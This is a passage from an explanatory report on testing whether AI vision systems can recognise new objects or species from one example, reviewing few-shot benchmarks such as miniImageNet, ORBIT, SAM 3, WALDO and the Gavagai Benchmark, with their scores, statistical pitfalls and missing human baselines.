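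### miniImageNet: from 47% to 96%

Vinyals and colleagues also created miniImageNet, because the full ImageNet was too cumbersome for quick experiments. It has 100 ImageNet classes with 600 photographs each, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. They trained on 80 classes and tested on the other 20. Later researchers mostly use a different split, with 64 classes for training, 16 for choosing settings and 20 for testing, so the earliest scores aren't strictly comparable with most later ones.

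Scores on miniImageNet's 5-way 1-shot test rose slowly at first. Matching networks scored 46.6% in 2016, and *Memory Matching Networks for One-Shot Image Recognition* (2018) reported a record 53.37%, 4.67 points above MAML. Hu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Pushing the Limits of Simple Pipelines for Few-Shot Learning*, then reached 95.3% by starting from an encoder already trained on ImageNet without labels. Fifty, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Context-Aware Meta-Learning*, got 96.2% with CAML, a model not trained specifically on miniImageNet's training classes.

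| System | Images from outside miniImageNet | Queries classified | 1-shot | 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching networks, 2016 | None | One by one | 46.6% | 60.0% |
| Memory matching networks, 2018 | None | One by one | 53.4% | 67.0% |
| Meta-Baseline | None | One by one | 68.6% | 83.7% |
| PT-MAP | None | As a batch | 82.9% | 88.8% |
| Hu and colleagues, 2022 | ImageNet, without labels | One by one | 95.3% | 98.4% |
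| CAML, 2023 | ImageNet with labels, and other datasets | One by one | 96.2% | 98.6% |

The figures for Meta-Baseline and PT-MAP come from Hu and colleagues' comparison. The PT-MAP figure is from a larger network than the one behind the 76.9% above, but its test also had equal numbers of queries per class.

In 2016, miniImageNet tested whether a system trained on 80 classes of object could recognise 20 classes it had never seen. The later systems had already seen those 20, because their encoders were trained on the whole of ImageNet, which contains all 100 miniImageNet classes and even the test photographs. CAML is a clear example. Fifty and colleagues froze a pretrained encoder and trained the rest of the model on few-shot tasks built from labelled images, including ImageNet's. They accurately say they did not train on the benchmark's own training portion, but readers could easily take this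 to mean that CAML learned the test classes from scratch.

Hu and colleagues measured how much the outside images contribute by training the same kinds of network on miniImageNet's 64 training classes, with and without pretraining on ImageNet, and running the 5-shot test. A small vision transformer scored 49.1% without pretraining and 98.0% with it, but part of that gap exists because this type of network needs a lot of data and learns badly from 64 classes. ResNet-50, an older design, went from 72.2% to 92.0%, which is probably a fairer estimate of what pretraining adds.

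Hu and colleagues acknowledge that overlap between training and test classes violates the traditional definition of few-shot learning, but they argue that it doesn't undermine a test of how quickly a system can build a classifier from a few labels. They also point out that CLIP, trained on a collection of captioned photographs that doesn't include ImageNet's, scored 98.1% in the 5-shot test, about as well as encoders trained on ImageNet. Exposure to the exact test photographs is therefore unlikely to explain the high scores, though exposure to the same kinds of things may well explain them, since ordinary captioned photographs contain many everyday objects.

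A score of 96% on miniImageNet shows that one image is enough to attach a label to a familiar category. For most practical uses, this is more relevant than whether a model can learn a new category. A shop that wants to sort photographs of its stock doesn't care whether the encoder has seen teapots before. The platypus milestone, however, requires the object to be new.

Less familiar categories can give much lower scores. Hu and colleagues took the small transformer that had scored 98.0% after training on ImageNet and miniImageNet, and tested it on 5-way 5-shot tasks from other fields, where guessing gets 20%. It got 93.0% on crop diseases and 86.0% on satellite images, but 50.1% on skin lesions and 27.3% on chest X-rays. With 50 examples per class, it still got only 41.4% on the X-rays. A miniImageNet score is therefore a poor guide to performance on other kinds of image. The low scores don't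 show that the system is worse than people, since most people without medical training would struggle with the medical images too.

Some researchers still train only within miniImageNet, and their scores remain far lower. *A Novel Lightweight Multi-Scale Branching Encoder for Few-Shot Image Classification* (2026) reports 52.81% for a new small network over 600 episodes. Its rerun of prototypical networks got 48.28%, 1.14 points below the original paper's result. It attributes the gap to unknown random seeds and settings. A gain of a point or so between two papers could easily come from such details.

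### One classifier, 10,000 tasks

A good average can hide poor results on particular tasks. *Predicting the Accuracy of a Few-Shot Classifier* (Bontonou, Béthune and Gripon, 2020) tested the same network and method on 10,000 5-way 5-shot tasks from miniImageNet, changing only the five classes and the photographs. Accuracy on a single task ranged from 55.6% to 98%.

In a related experiment, the standard deviation between tasks was 5.85 points. Over 600 episodes, this would give an interval of about ±0.5 points around the average, but the likely range for a single new task is about ±11 points. Someone who plans to use the system on five particular animals needs the second figure, though readers often judge the system's reliability by the first.

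To find out where the variation came from, Bontonou and colleagues held one factor fixed at a time. The standard deviation was about 2 points with the same five classes and different labelled photographs, and 4.4 with different classes. The hard tasks contained classes that the network represented similarly. Its representations of mammals overlapped a good deal, and it confused lions with African hunting dogs, perhaps because both often appear against a desert background. Almost the same pairs of classes were similar in a second network with a different design. People would rarely mistake a lion for a dog, so tasks that are hard for a machine may be easy for people.

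The choice of photograph matters much more with one labelled example than with five. Luo and colleagues repeated a one-shot test on satellite images with DINOv2, keeping the classes the same and changing the labelled examples. Accuracy on single tasks ranged from under 50% to over 80%. They criticise earlier papers for reporting the average of one to three such tasks without a confidence interval, since another draw of examples could reverse the ranking of the systems.

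*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Shimabucoro, Hospedales and Gouk, 2023) explains when an average across tasks is the right measure. A service that learns each user's taste from a few examples faces thousands of small tasks, and it can succeed even if it does badly for a few users. In medicine, one task may be one disease, and a system that fails on it will repeatedly misdiagnose patients, however well it does on other diseases.

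They also asked whether a user could predict the accuracy on a particular task from the labelled examples alone. The best method they tried sets aside a fifth of the examples, trains the system on the rest, tests it on the fifth set aside, and repeats this until every example has been tested. This method can't be used with only one example per class. In 5-way 5-shot tests, its estimates were still wrong by 5 to 14 percentage points on average, depending on the system and dataset.

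A machine that matches people on average could be ten points better on half the tasks and ten points worse on the other half. To support a claim that a machine matches people on nearly any new object, the tester should therefore also report how often it falls well short of them on a single task, and by how much. A claim about one named animal requires testing that animal, even if the machine's average on other animals is high.

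## Testing recognition across real-world scenes

Photographs in few-shot benchmarks usually show one object, large and in focus. The platypus milestone requires real-world scenes in "a wide variety of settings". A system that does well on miniImageNet may still fail when the animal is far away, half under water or missing from the picture.

### What a scene adds to a cropped picture

A single labelled photograph shows an animal from one side, at one distance and in one light. To recognise the animal from a new viewpoint, the system has to use what it has learned about other animals to predict what the parts missing from the photograph look like.

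Objects photographed from farther away show less detail. In *WALDO*, Gupta, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested a detector on cluttered scenes in which the typical object's longer side was 5.6% of the photograph's shorter side. Their encoders divide an image into a grid of 24 by 24 patches, so such an object would cover little more than one patch. The researchers therefore ran the encoder on 72 regions of each photograph at four scales.

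Lighting changes colours, so wet brown fur can look black at dusk. Occlusion, when something blocks part of the view, may hide a distinctive part such as the bill. Clutter adds parts that belong to something else. If an otter is swimming next to a duck, an encoder that sums up the whole photograph in one embedding may mix the otter's brown fur with the duck's bill. An unusual background, such as a kitchen floor, removes a clue for a system that has linked platypuses with rivers.

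In *ORBIT*, Massiceti, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021) compared the kinds of variation in few-shot datasets. They report that miniImageNet varies the lighting and background but not the viewpoint, and has no badly framed or blurred objects.

### Scenes without the object

Most photos in a person's collection show none of the animals being searched for, and 5-way tests leave out this case. Testers therefore need to measure the false-alarm rate, the share of photos without the animal that the system wrongly flags.

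Suppose a platypus detector responds to 95% of photographs with a platypus and to 1% of photographs without one, and four equally accurate detectors recognise the echidna, numbat, quoll and bilby. In a 5-way test, the system names the animal whose detector responds to the photograph. If several respond, it guesses among them, and if none does, it guesses among all five. If the detectors' errors are independent, the system names the right animal in 94% of the photographs.

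Now the platypus detector searches 10,000 photographs, ten of which show a platypus. It flags nine or ten of those, but also about 100 of the other 9,990, so roughly nine in ten flagged photographs show no platypus. The table shows the same calculation for other false-alarm rates.

| False-alarm rate | 5-way accuracy | False alarms in the search | Flagged photographs that show a platypus |
|---|---|---|---|
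| 5% | 87% | 500 | 2% |
| 1% | 94% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 96% | 10 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 96% | 1 | 90% |

Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% makes the search far more useful, but it adds only about two points to the 5-way score. Balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rate and the share of other photographs correctly rejected, also rises only slightly, from 97.0% for the detector with 100 false alarms to 97.5% for the detector with one.

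A tester needs many photographs to show that a false-alarm rate is low. If a system makes no false alarms on *n* photographs without the animal, its true false-alarm rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 such photographs, even if the system makes no false alarms on them.

Searching each photograph in pieces makes this harder, because every piece is another chance for an error. With 72 independent pieces and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per piece, about 7% of the photographs without a platypus would produce at least one false alarm. That share should be somewhat lower when the pieces overlap, since their errors tend to fall on the same photographs.

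### Naming the object: ORBIT

The simplest scene test, ORBIT, only requires a system to name an object. Massiceti and colleagues built it for a phone app that blind people could teach to recognise their own belongings. For the dataset, 77 blind or low-vision people filmed 486 objects, such as keys, remote controls and wallets. They made "clean" videos of each object alone and "clutter" videos of it among other things. In the main test, the system learns a person's objects from the clean videos and then has to name the right one in every frame of the clutter videos.

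The researchers tried four methods, including prototypical networks and MAML. On average, these identified the object correctly in 65% to 71% of frames in new clean videos, but only 50% to 54% in cluttered ones. Everyone in the test group had at least five objects, so guessing would be right at most 20% of the time. Accuracy varied widely between people, and for some of them prototypical networks got only about 25% of frames right.

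Massiceti and colleagues also list a "best possible" frame accuracy of 95%. This is the share of frames in which the object is in view, not a human baseline.

ORBIT is not a one-shot test, because people recorded about six clean videos of each object, with hundreds of frames in each video. The system always has to name one of the person's objects, and Massiceti and colleagues leave for future work the case where none of them is in the frame.

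The four methods are older than today's encoders, so the drop in scores from clean to cluttered videos is now more informative than the scores themselves. *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (2025) tests newer models on 1,069 ORBIT clips. But the videos have been public since 2021, so a current model may have trained on them.

### Finding every object: Roboflow100-VL

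In object detection, a system draws a box around each object and names it. The usual score is mean average precision, or mAP, which runs from 0 to 100. A box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box, divided by the total area the two cover, passes a cut-off. The scorer ranks the boxes by the system's confidence and checks what fraction are correct as the system finds more of the true objects. The final score is an average over all classes and ten cut-offs from 50% to 95%.

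This score depends heavily on where the box is placed. If a box is the right size but sits a fifth of its width too far to one side, the fit is 67%, and the box fails six of the ten cut-offs. A system can therefore recognise the object correctly and still get a low mAP, and the platypus milestone doesn't mention boxes.

Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues (2025) built *Roboflow100-VL* from 100 detection datasets, with 564 classes that they thought would be rare in the web data used to train models. The images include X-rays, aerial photographs, factory defects and plants. In the few-shot version, the system gets ten labelled objects per class.

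The best results come from fine-tuning a pretrained detector, which means adjusting its weights on the new examples. In *SAM 3*, Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Meta's model of the same name, which finds and outlines objects. In *A Closer Look at Cross-Domain Few-Shot Object Detection*, Yu, Sha and colleagues (2026) changed a detector so that its last layers run in parallel, and averaged those layers' predictions.

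| System | Labelled objects per class | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, class names only | 0 | 13.3 |
| GroundingDINO, class names only | 0 | 15.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, example images in the prompt | 10 | 9.2 |
| GroundingDINO, fine-tuned | 10 | 33.3 |
| SAM 3, fine-tuned | 10 | 36.5 |
| Yu and colleagues | 10 | 41.9 |
| YOLOv11m, an ordinary detector | The full training set | 56.5 |

Ten examples help a lot when a system uses them to change its weights. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse with example images in its prompt than with class names, which fits the earlier evidence that such models make poor use of example images. Prompting has improved since then. *DetPO* (2026) searches automatically for better prompts and got Gemini 3 Pro to 26.4 on 20 of the datasets, still well below the 50.1 that the winners of a 2025 competition reached on the same 20.

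*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) reports that few-shot scores on this subset varied by 20% to 28% when only the random seed changed, so small differences between methods mean little. Yu and colleagues also adjust the speed of learning based on performance on validation images, and a tester should count any labels used that way.

Yu and colleagues also ran a true one-shot test on six other datasets. Their detector averaged 34.9 with one example per class and 47.9 with ten, while a similar detector given only the class names averaged 20.8. The benefit of the first example varied widely between datasets. It raised the score from 7.3 to 49.1 on ArTaxOr, which contains photographs of insects and other arthropods, but only from 42.0 to 42.7 on underwater photographs of fish, probably because the detector could already recognize fish.

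Detection tests can also hide a model's tendency to report absent objects. Robicheaux and colleagues found that the developers of Qwen2.5-VL had tested it on an older benchmark by asking only about classes present in each image, which gave a score of 43.1. When Robicheaux and colleagues asked about every class, the score fell to 30.9 because the model could now report objects that weren't there.

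### Outlining objects from a phrase or an example: SAM 3

Carion and colleagues score presence separately from location. For presence they use the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect answers and about 0 for guessing. With *H* hits, *M* misses, *F* false alarms and *C* correct rejections, it is

(*H* · *C* − *F* · *M*) / √((*H* + *F*)(*H* + *M*)(*C* + *F*)(*C* + *M*))

The platypus detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would score only 0.29 in its search of 10,000 photographs, so this measure does depend on how rare the object is. Carion and colleagues multiply this measure by a score for the outlines, which they calculate only on images that contain the object.

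They prompted SAM 3 with short phrases such as "yellow school bus" and compared it with human annotators:

| | Presence | Outlines | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.94 | 77.0 | 72.8 |
| SAM 3 | 0.82 | 65.9 | 54.1 |

People score well below 100, probably in part because they disagree about what a phrase covers, such as whether a mirror includes its frame. In November 2025, SAM 3 scored lower than people on both parts of the test. But the test gives no example image, and most adults know what a yellow school bus looks like, so the human baseline measures how well people recognise named things.

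Deciding whether something is present seems to be partly a separate skill from outlining it. Carion and colleagues varied how many absent things the model was asked about per training image, choosing ones it was likely to mistake for something in the picture. Going from none to 30 raised the presence score from 0.44 to 0.68 and left the outline score almost unchanged. A system trained mainly on images containing the target may therefore be much worse at recognizing that the target is absent than at finding it when it is there.

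SAM 3 can also work from an example: the user draws a box around one object, and the model looks for others like it. On COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, using a box instead of a phrase raised average precision from 58.8 to 76.8. However, the box is in the same photograph as the objects to be found, so the camera, light and background don't change. The test also includes only photographs that contain the object. It measures how well SAM 3 can find the other sheep in a field after someone has marked one, which is much easier than recognising a sheep in a different photograph.

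### Searching for one particular object

Gupta and colleagues' test is closer to a search through a collection. Their WALDO detector gets one studio photograph of a particular object, such as a mug, and has to find that same object in a cluttered scene or report that it is absent. They tested it with 20 objects it had not trained on, looking for each in all 160 scenes. The object was absent in 78% of these 3,200 searches. WALDO could find these new objects, while a vision-language model and a detector guided by the example image almost never found the right one.

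Using every scene for every object keeps the scene from giving away the answer. Gupta and colleagues learned to watch for such clues from an early version of their training images, in which the number of objects alone was enough to tell whether the target was present 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A platypus test would have a similar flaw if every photograph without a platypus showed dry land. Using photographs of the same rivers with and without a platypus would fix this.

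Unlike the platypus milestone, which involves finding a kind of animal, WALDO involves finding an individual item. Its target is also much more common, since it is present 22% of the time, compared with one platypus in a thousand photographs.

| Test | Task | Examples given | Includes absent objects | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORBIT | Name the object in each frame | Several videos per object | No | No |
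| Roboflow100-VL | Box every object | Ten objects per class | Yes | No |
| SAM 3 with a phrase | Outline every object | None | Yes | Yes |
| SAM 3 with an example | Find every similar object | One box in the same photograph | No | No |
| WALDO | Find one particular object | One photograph | Yes | No |

The only human score is from the test that gives no example, so these results can't show whether a machine matches people at recognising a new object in scenes after seeing it once.

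### How people do with clutter, odd poses and 3D shape

Other studies compare people and machines on one scene factor at a time. In *Finding any Waldo with zero-shot invariant and efficient visual search*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2018) tracked people's eyes as they searched 240 cluttered photographs for an object. People first saw a different picture of the object, such as Minnie Mouse in another dress. They needed 6.2 fixations (pauses of the eye) on average, and failed to find the object within 20 seconds in 16% of the photographs. A machine could therefore miss quite a few objects in clutter and still match people.

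The targets in those photographs were mostly familiar kinds of things. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used 1,860 invented objects. People found the new objects in slightly fewer fixations than familiar ones (2.42 versus 2.54 on average), though the researchers suspect that the two sets differed a little in difficulty. Random looking would take 3.5 fixations. Each display had six separate objects arranged in a ring, so the experiment did not test search in clutter. In half of the trials with new objects, the target looked exactly as it had in the example. The target was always present, both here and in the photographs, so neither experiment gives a human false-alarm rate.

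*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested people and machines on rotated 3D models of 51 objects. For each rotated object, they had to choose between two names. People with unlimited time got 98.9% right, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash got 97.7%, and the best of five networks built only for vision got 70.1%.

Nearly half of the rotated images were ones another vision network had got wrong, which may have put networks at a disadvantage. On the remaining images, people still scored close to 100%, while the best vision network scored 82%. When people saw each image for only 40 or 150 milliseconds, their accuracy dropped towards that of the networks, so testing people only under these time limits would have hidden most of the gap.

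All 51 objects come from ImageNet classes, so people and machines already knew them. The study is good evidence about recognising familiar objects from odd angles, but not about learning new objects. It also showed the objects without backgrounds, and all its models date from 2024 or earlier.

In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) tested whether models and more than 300 people could tell that two pictures showed the same object from different angles. Each trial had two views of one object and one view of another, and the task was to pick the odd one out. The objects included chairs, tables and nonsense shapes. The best model, VGGT, had learned to predict depth and camera position from multiple pictures of the same place.

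VGGT scored 83.0% and people scored 78.9%, on a scale where guessing is 0% and a perfect score is 100%. The difference was not statistically significant. That alone doesn't show that they perform equally well, but the reported statistics imply a 95% interval for the difference that runs from about one point below people to nine points above them, so VGGT is unlikely to be much worse.

DINOv2, the image encoder inside VGGT, scored only 28.5% when the researchers used it alone. This suggests that one-shot classifiers built on such encoders can do well when the example and the query show an object from similar sides, but much less well when the object has turned.

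Bonnen and colleagues included unfamiliar objects, so VGGT could not rely on names. But every trial showed all three pictures at once, and the task did not require learning a class whose members differ from one another. The result covers one part of the platypus test, recognising the same shape from a new angle.

### A checklist for "a wide variety of settings"

The milestone doesn't list any settings, so the tester has to choose them. The following set would be hard to dismiss as too narrow. The proportions are judgement calls, except for the smallest size, which is close to that of the typical object in Gupta and colleagues' scenes.

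| Condition | Photographs to include |
|---|---|
| Viewpoint | Front, side, back and above, with some that show a side the example didn't |
| Distance | From filling the frame down to about 5% of the photograph's shorter side |
| Lighting | Bright sun, shade, dusk and artificial light |
| Occlusion | About a quarter hidden and about half hidden, sometimes including the most distinctive part |
| Clutter | Other things nearby with similar colours or parts |
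| Background | The usual habitat and places where the animal rarely appears |
| Several animals | Two or more of the new kind, and the new kind next to a look-alike |
| Image quality | Blur, poor framing and ordinary phone pictures |
| Absence | The same places without the animal, some with look-alikes and some with nothing similar |

Most photographs will combine several conditions, but each condition also needs some photographs in which little else is difficult. Otherwise the tester can't tell whether a system failed because of the dusk or the distance. The example photograph should come from a different place and camera than the test photographs.

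The tester should report the scores of people and the machine for every condition. If both are about 90% accurate, it takes roughly 110 independent answers from people and as many from the machine to show that the machine is at most ten points worse in a single condition. Photographs without the animal need a larger sample, and the tester should report the number of false alarms per thousand of these photographs.

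If the judge accepts an average score, the tester has to set the mix of conditions before anyone takes the test. A machine that beats people on close-ups but loses to them on distant views can average higher or lower than people, depending only on the proportion of close-ups in the test.

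## Tests with species and objects that models had not seen

Two tests from 2026 come closer than earlier ones to giving a model something new. The Gavagai Benchmark, which Ogata and colleagues published in November, uses species that biologists first described in 2025 or later. In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) gave invented objects made-up names, then altered the objects step by step to see when people and models would stop using the names.

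### Ruling out what the example could mean

The Gavagai Benchmark takes its name from Quine's own example of an ambiguous new word, "gavagai", which someone says in the presence of a rabbit. Ogata and colleagues use sets to describe how negative examples reduce the ambiguity. They write V(I) for the visual attributes in an image I, and I⁺ for the positive example, the one picture of the new species. Any non-empty set *h* of attributes from V(I⁺) could define the species. The model also gets negative examples, I₁⁻, I₂⁻ and so on, which show other species. A candidate survives only if no negative has all of its attributes:

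H = { *h* ⊆ V(I⁺) : *h* ≠ ∅ and *h* ⊈ V(Iⱼ⁻) for every *j* }

Suppose the positive example is a green lizard with stripes and a crest. These three attributes allow seven candidates. The first negative example is a green lizard with a crest but no stripes, which rules out "crest", "green" and "crest and green". The second is a green lizard with stripes but no crest, which rules out "stripes" and "stripes and green". Two candidates are left, "stripes and crest" and "stripes, crest and green".

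A new photograph of a crested lizard without stripes is now easy to classify, because both candidate rules exclude it. A brown lizard with stripes and a crest is still undecided, because being green could still be a requirement. Both negative examples were green, which shows only that being green is not enough to belong to the species.

Ogata and colleagues score the answers by balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on positive queries and its accuracy on negative ones. In part of their benchmark, each episode has two positive queries and six negative ones. A model that always answered "negative" would get 75% of these queries right, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing.

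### New species, with closer and closer relatives

For the main test, Ogata and colleagues started from 2,418 articles about new species. They dropped fossils, species that look the same as others from the outside, and articles without natural photographs, which left 285 animals and 12 fungi. For each species, the model sees one positive and three negative images, then judges four to eight new images one at a time, half of which show the new species. The prompt labels the examples "positive" or "negative" and gives no names.

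Each species appears in up to five episodes, which differ in how closely the other organisms are related to it. In the easiest, the other organisms share only its phylum, so a new frog may appear with a loach, a turtle and an anglerfish. In the hardest, they belong to the same genus, so a new jumping spider appears with other jumping spiders of similar build and colours. The table gives balanced accuracy for some of the models.

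| Model | Same genus | Same family | Same order | Same class | Same phylum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra (OpenAI) | 75.7% | 79.1% | 82.9% | 95.5% | 97.5% | 86.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 76.2% | 80.4% | 82.2% | 94.4% | 92.6% | 85.2% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 73.4% | 79.1% | 84.6% | 96.4% | 97.1% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 72.2% | 78.8% | 82.7% | 97.1% | 96.1% | 85.4% |
| BioCLIP 2 | 68.2% | 73.0% | 76.3% | 92.0% | 82.6% | 78.4% |
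| DINOv2 | 63.9% | 67.7% | 72.3% | 91.8% | 81.8% | 75.5% |

The last two rows show encoders, which accept an image if its embedding is more similar to the positive example than to the negatives on average. The vision-language models beat BioCLIP 2 even though it was trained specifically on pictures of organisms.

Given one picture of a species that is new to science, current models accept other individuals of that species and reject distant relatives almost without error. They do worse when the other species belong to the same genus, where the best score is 76.2%, only about halfway between guessing and perfect. If the errors are evenly split between wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, the model wrongly accepts about one close relative in four.

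Some of that shortfall may come from the test rather than the models. Nobody controls the attributes in a photograph of a real species, so the examples may fit more than one answer, as with the brown lizard. Even a perfect reasoner might therefore score below 100%.

The platypus has no living relatives in its genus or family. A search for platypus photographs would most often confuse it with animals like otters and beavers, which share only its class, so the same-class column is the closest guide to how models would do. The two commercial models score about 95% in that column. AI Impacts' wording lets a judge choose either something as odd as a platypus or a new jumping spider, which would be a much harder test.

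Two open-weight models, Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3-VL-32B, match the commercial ones on average. The commercial models lead by a few points only when distinguishing species of the same genus.

Ogata and colleagues also tried making the open-weight models reason in stages. The model first lists parts of the animal in the positive example that might matter, then checks each against the labelled images, keeps the best candidate and looks for it in the query. In one episode the model picked out a barbel, a whisker-like feeler near a fish's mouth, and got every query right. On average, however, the method raised Qwen3-VL-32B by only 1.1 points and Gemma 4 31B by 2.1, and it lowered InternVL3.5-38B by 1.8. Reasoning in stages helps little if a model can't detect the small differences between similar animals. When the animals to be told apart belonged to the same genus, the method gave almost no gain,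 and InternVL3.5-38B fell from 73.4% to 65.4%.

### Artificial animals, and a hint that gives away two things

To control the attributes, Ogata and colleagues also generated pictures of animals with unusual skins, such as a horse with snake scales and cow patches. Each picture combines one of eight body shapes, five textures and five patterns. Human checkers accepted 1,103 of the 1,600 pictures. Each episode has three versions that differ only in their negative examples. If the positive example is a horse and a negative is a pig with the same skin, the concept must be the horse shape. If the negative is instead a horse with the same texture but a different pattern, the concept must be the pattern.

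GPT-6.1 Terra scored 71.4% and Gemini 4 Argon 74.8% when given only labelled pictures. Their scores rose to 88.6% and 90.4% after the researchers told them that the animals vary in shape, texture and pattern, and that exactly one of these matters.

The models may be able to eliminate hypotheses but not know which attributes to consider. However, Ogata and colleagues warn that the hint also supplies a second piece of information, that only *one* attribute matters. Without it, the negatives don't settle the answer, because every positive query in this part shares a single attribute with the example. A model that suspects the concept is "horse with snake scales" will reject a woolly horse, and none of the labelled pictures contradicts it. The pictures therefore don't determine the correct answers to the positive queries, which make up a quarter of the total, so some of the low score without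 the hint comes from the question rather than the model.

They separated the two pieces of information for six open-weight models. These are the three largest, with the commercial models for comparison:

| Model | Labels only | Told that one rule explains them | Rule, and only one attribute matters | Rule, and the kinds of attribute | All of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 71.4% | – | – | – | 88.6% |
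| Gemini 4 Argon | 74.8% | – | – | – | 90.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60.5% | 63.1% | 59.3% | 65.6% | 67.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 55.1% | 59.0% | 61.9% | 62.8% | 65.9% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 58.4% | 60.7% | 61.5% | 60.1% | 61.7% |

Gemma 4 31B's gain came from naming the kinds of attribute. Qwen3-VL-32B gained from both pieces, and InternVL3.5-38B gained little from either. Ogata and colleagues did not run these versions on the commercial models, partly because of cost, so it is unknown how much of those models' gain of 16 to 17 points came from each piece.

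Another experiment replaced the pictures with correct written descriptions, such as "shape: horse, texture: sheep wool, pattern: plain". InternVL3.5-38B's score rose from 61.7% to 95.9%, so its main difficulty was recognizing what the pictures showed. Gemma 4 12B's score fell from 61.0% to 55.3%. It made no mistakes when the researchers told it the rule, so its difficulty was working the rule out. Models also did worse when they had to combine negatives than when one was enough. With written descriptions, Gemma 4 31B scored 95.4% when a single negative ruled out both wrong attributes and 71.7% when it took two.

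Oddly, Gemma 4 12B did as well as GPT-6.1 Terra on the real species. The encoders show a similar pattern, with DINOv2 scoring 60.8% on the artificial animals and 75.5% on the real species. This is probably because real species differ in many ways at once, so a model can often succeed by judging overall resemblance, without working out what defines the species. That is a good way to recognise a species, but it makes the species scores weak evidence that a model can reason from negatives.

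### How close this comes to the platypus test

The Gavagai Benchmark meets the milestone's condition on newness better than the standard few-shot benchmarks do, but models may still have seen some of its species in training. The two commercial models came out in 2026, so some of the 2025 species descriptions may have been online before the models' training ended, and photographs of a species can be older than its name. A model would gain little from having read about a species, though, because the prompts leave out the names.

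The scenes are a bigger departure, because Ogata and colleagues cropped each organism and replaced its background with black. They did this because the positive images came from scientific articles and many of the negatives from iNaturalist, a site where people post wildlife sightings, so a model might have told the two apart by photographic style. As a check, they compared each model's false-alarm rates on negatives from articles and from iNaturalist, and found them close. But with a black background, the model no longer has to find the animal, and dusk or clutter can do little to hide it. Some images may even show preserved museum specimens.

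The model also receives three labelled negatives along with its one positive example. The milestone's rules allow this, but the negatives were chosen for their relationship to the new species, and at the genus level they help the model find the differences that matter. People who see one picture of a new animal don't usually also see pictures of its closest look-alikes. Ogata and colleagues found that scores generally rose with more negatives, especially against close relatives.

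The largest gap is that no people took the test. The human checkers only judged whether the generated pictures had come out right. Most people have never had to tell one jumping spider from another, so a score of 76% against species of the same genus may be well below or well above what a typical person would get.

Filling this gap would take fairly little work, because the pictures already exist. At an accuracy of 76%, showing that a model is at most three percentage points worse than people takes roughly 2,500 independent answers from the model and as many from people. The genus-level episodes fall short of this, with between 1,168 and 2,336 queries. Adjusting for shared queries and for similar answers about one species would change the required number in opposite directions.

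### When people stop using a new name

Tür and colleagues did collect human answers. Their Novel Visual References Dataset (NVRD) has 90 things with made-up names. Thirty are familiar, such as a chair that the researchers call a "blomwich". Another 30 are mixtures, such as a boar crossed with a toaster or a lion with bird feathers. The last 30 resemble nothing in particular. An image generator made them from instructions that combined, for example, a lopsided hourglass shape with an oily black resin.

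The researchers then altered each picture in 11 ways, in up to 20 steps. Some changes, such as noise, blockiness or a colour filter, affect only the image. Others add parts to the object, remove them or warp its shape. Each step builds on the previous one, so the object looks less and less like the original. The full set has 19,176 images.

Thirty people each saw 80 pairs of pictures, an original beside an altered version, and rated from 1 to 7 whether both could have the same made-up name. Three people rated each of 800 pairs, for 2,400 ratings. They took about five seconds a pair. Five models gave ratings for the same kind of question.

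Both people's and models' ratings fell most when the object gained or lost parts, and less when its colour or texture changed. Tür and colleagues measured the agreement between people and models with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. It ranged from 0.74 for Idefics-3 8B to 0.92 for GPT-4o mini.

Those figures cover 56 averages, one for each combination of seven kinds of change and eight levels of severity. Much of the agreement arises because people and models both gave more weight to a missing leg than to a new colour. Within a single kind of change, the agreement was much less reliable. Gemini 2.5 Flash's correlation with people was 0.40 for warped shapes and −0.25 for changed backgrounds, although each of these correlations is based on only eight averages.

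The models were also much more likely than people to keep using the name. By the tenth step of removing parts or warping the shape, people's average rating had fallen below 3, meaning they mostly disagreed that the name still applied, while most models' ratings were still between 4 and 6. Psychologists call this over-extension, as when a toddler calls every four-legged animal a dog. In a search through photographs, it would cause false alarms.

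One possible explanation is that the models agree with whatever they are asked. To test this, Tür and colleagues tested Qwen2-VL 7B on 1,000 pairs of pictures that showed two entirely different objects. Its most common rating was 3, but it gave 30% of the pairs a 6, and in most of those the second picture showed one of the invented objects. In the human study, each of the 30 participants saw five pairs of unrelated pictures as attention checks, and all of them rejected every pair.

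People also treated new things differently from familiar ones, and the models mostly didn't. By the last step, people rated the invented objects about two points lower than the familiar ones. People who know chairs can tell that a badly damaged one is still a chair, but nobody knows how much a boar-toaster can change and still be a boar-toaster. If people in a human baseline learn a made-up name for a familiar animal, they will probably apply it more broadly than they would the name of a truly new one, which would make the baseline wrong in a way that is hard to correct afterwards.

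In a separate experiment without people, the models had to produce the name themselves. Each model saw the original with its made-up name, four similar-looking pictures with ordinary captions, and then an altered version of the original to label. The models used the made-up name most often for the invented objects and least often for the familiar ones. GPT-4o mini in particular tended to revert to the ordinary word. A tester who renames a platypus "wug" and asks an open question may therefore mark a model wrong for answering "platypus", although that answer is little evidence of whether the model learned from the picture. Offering a fixed list of names avoids this problem.

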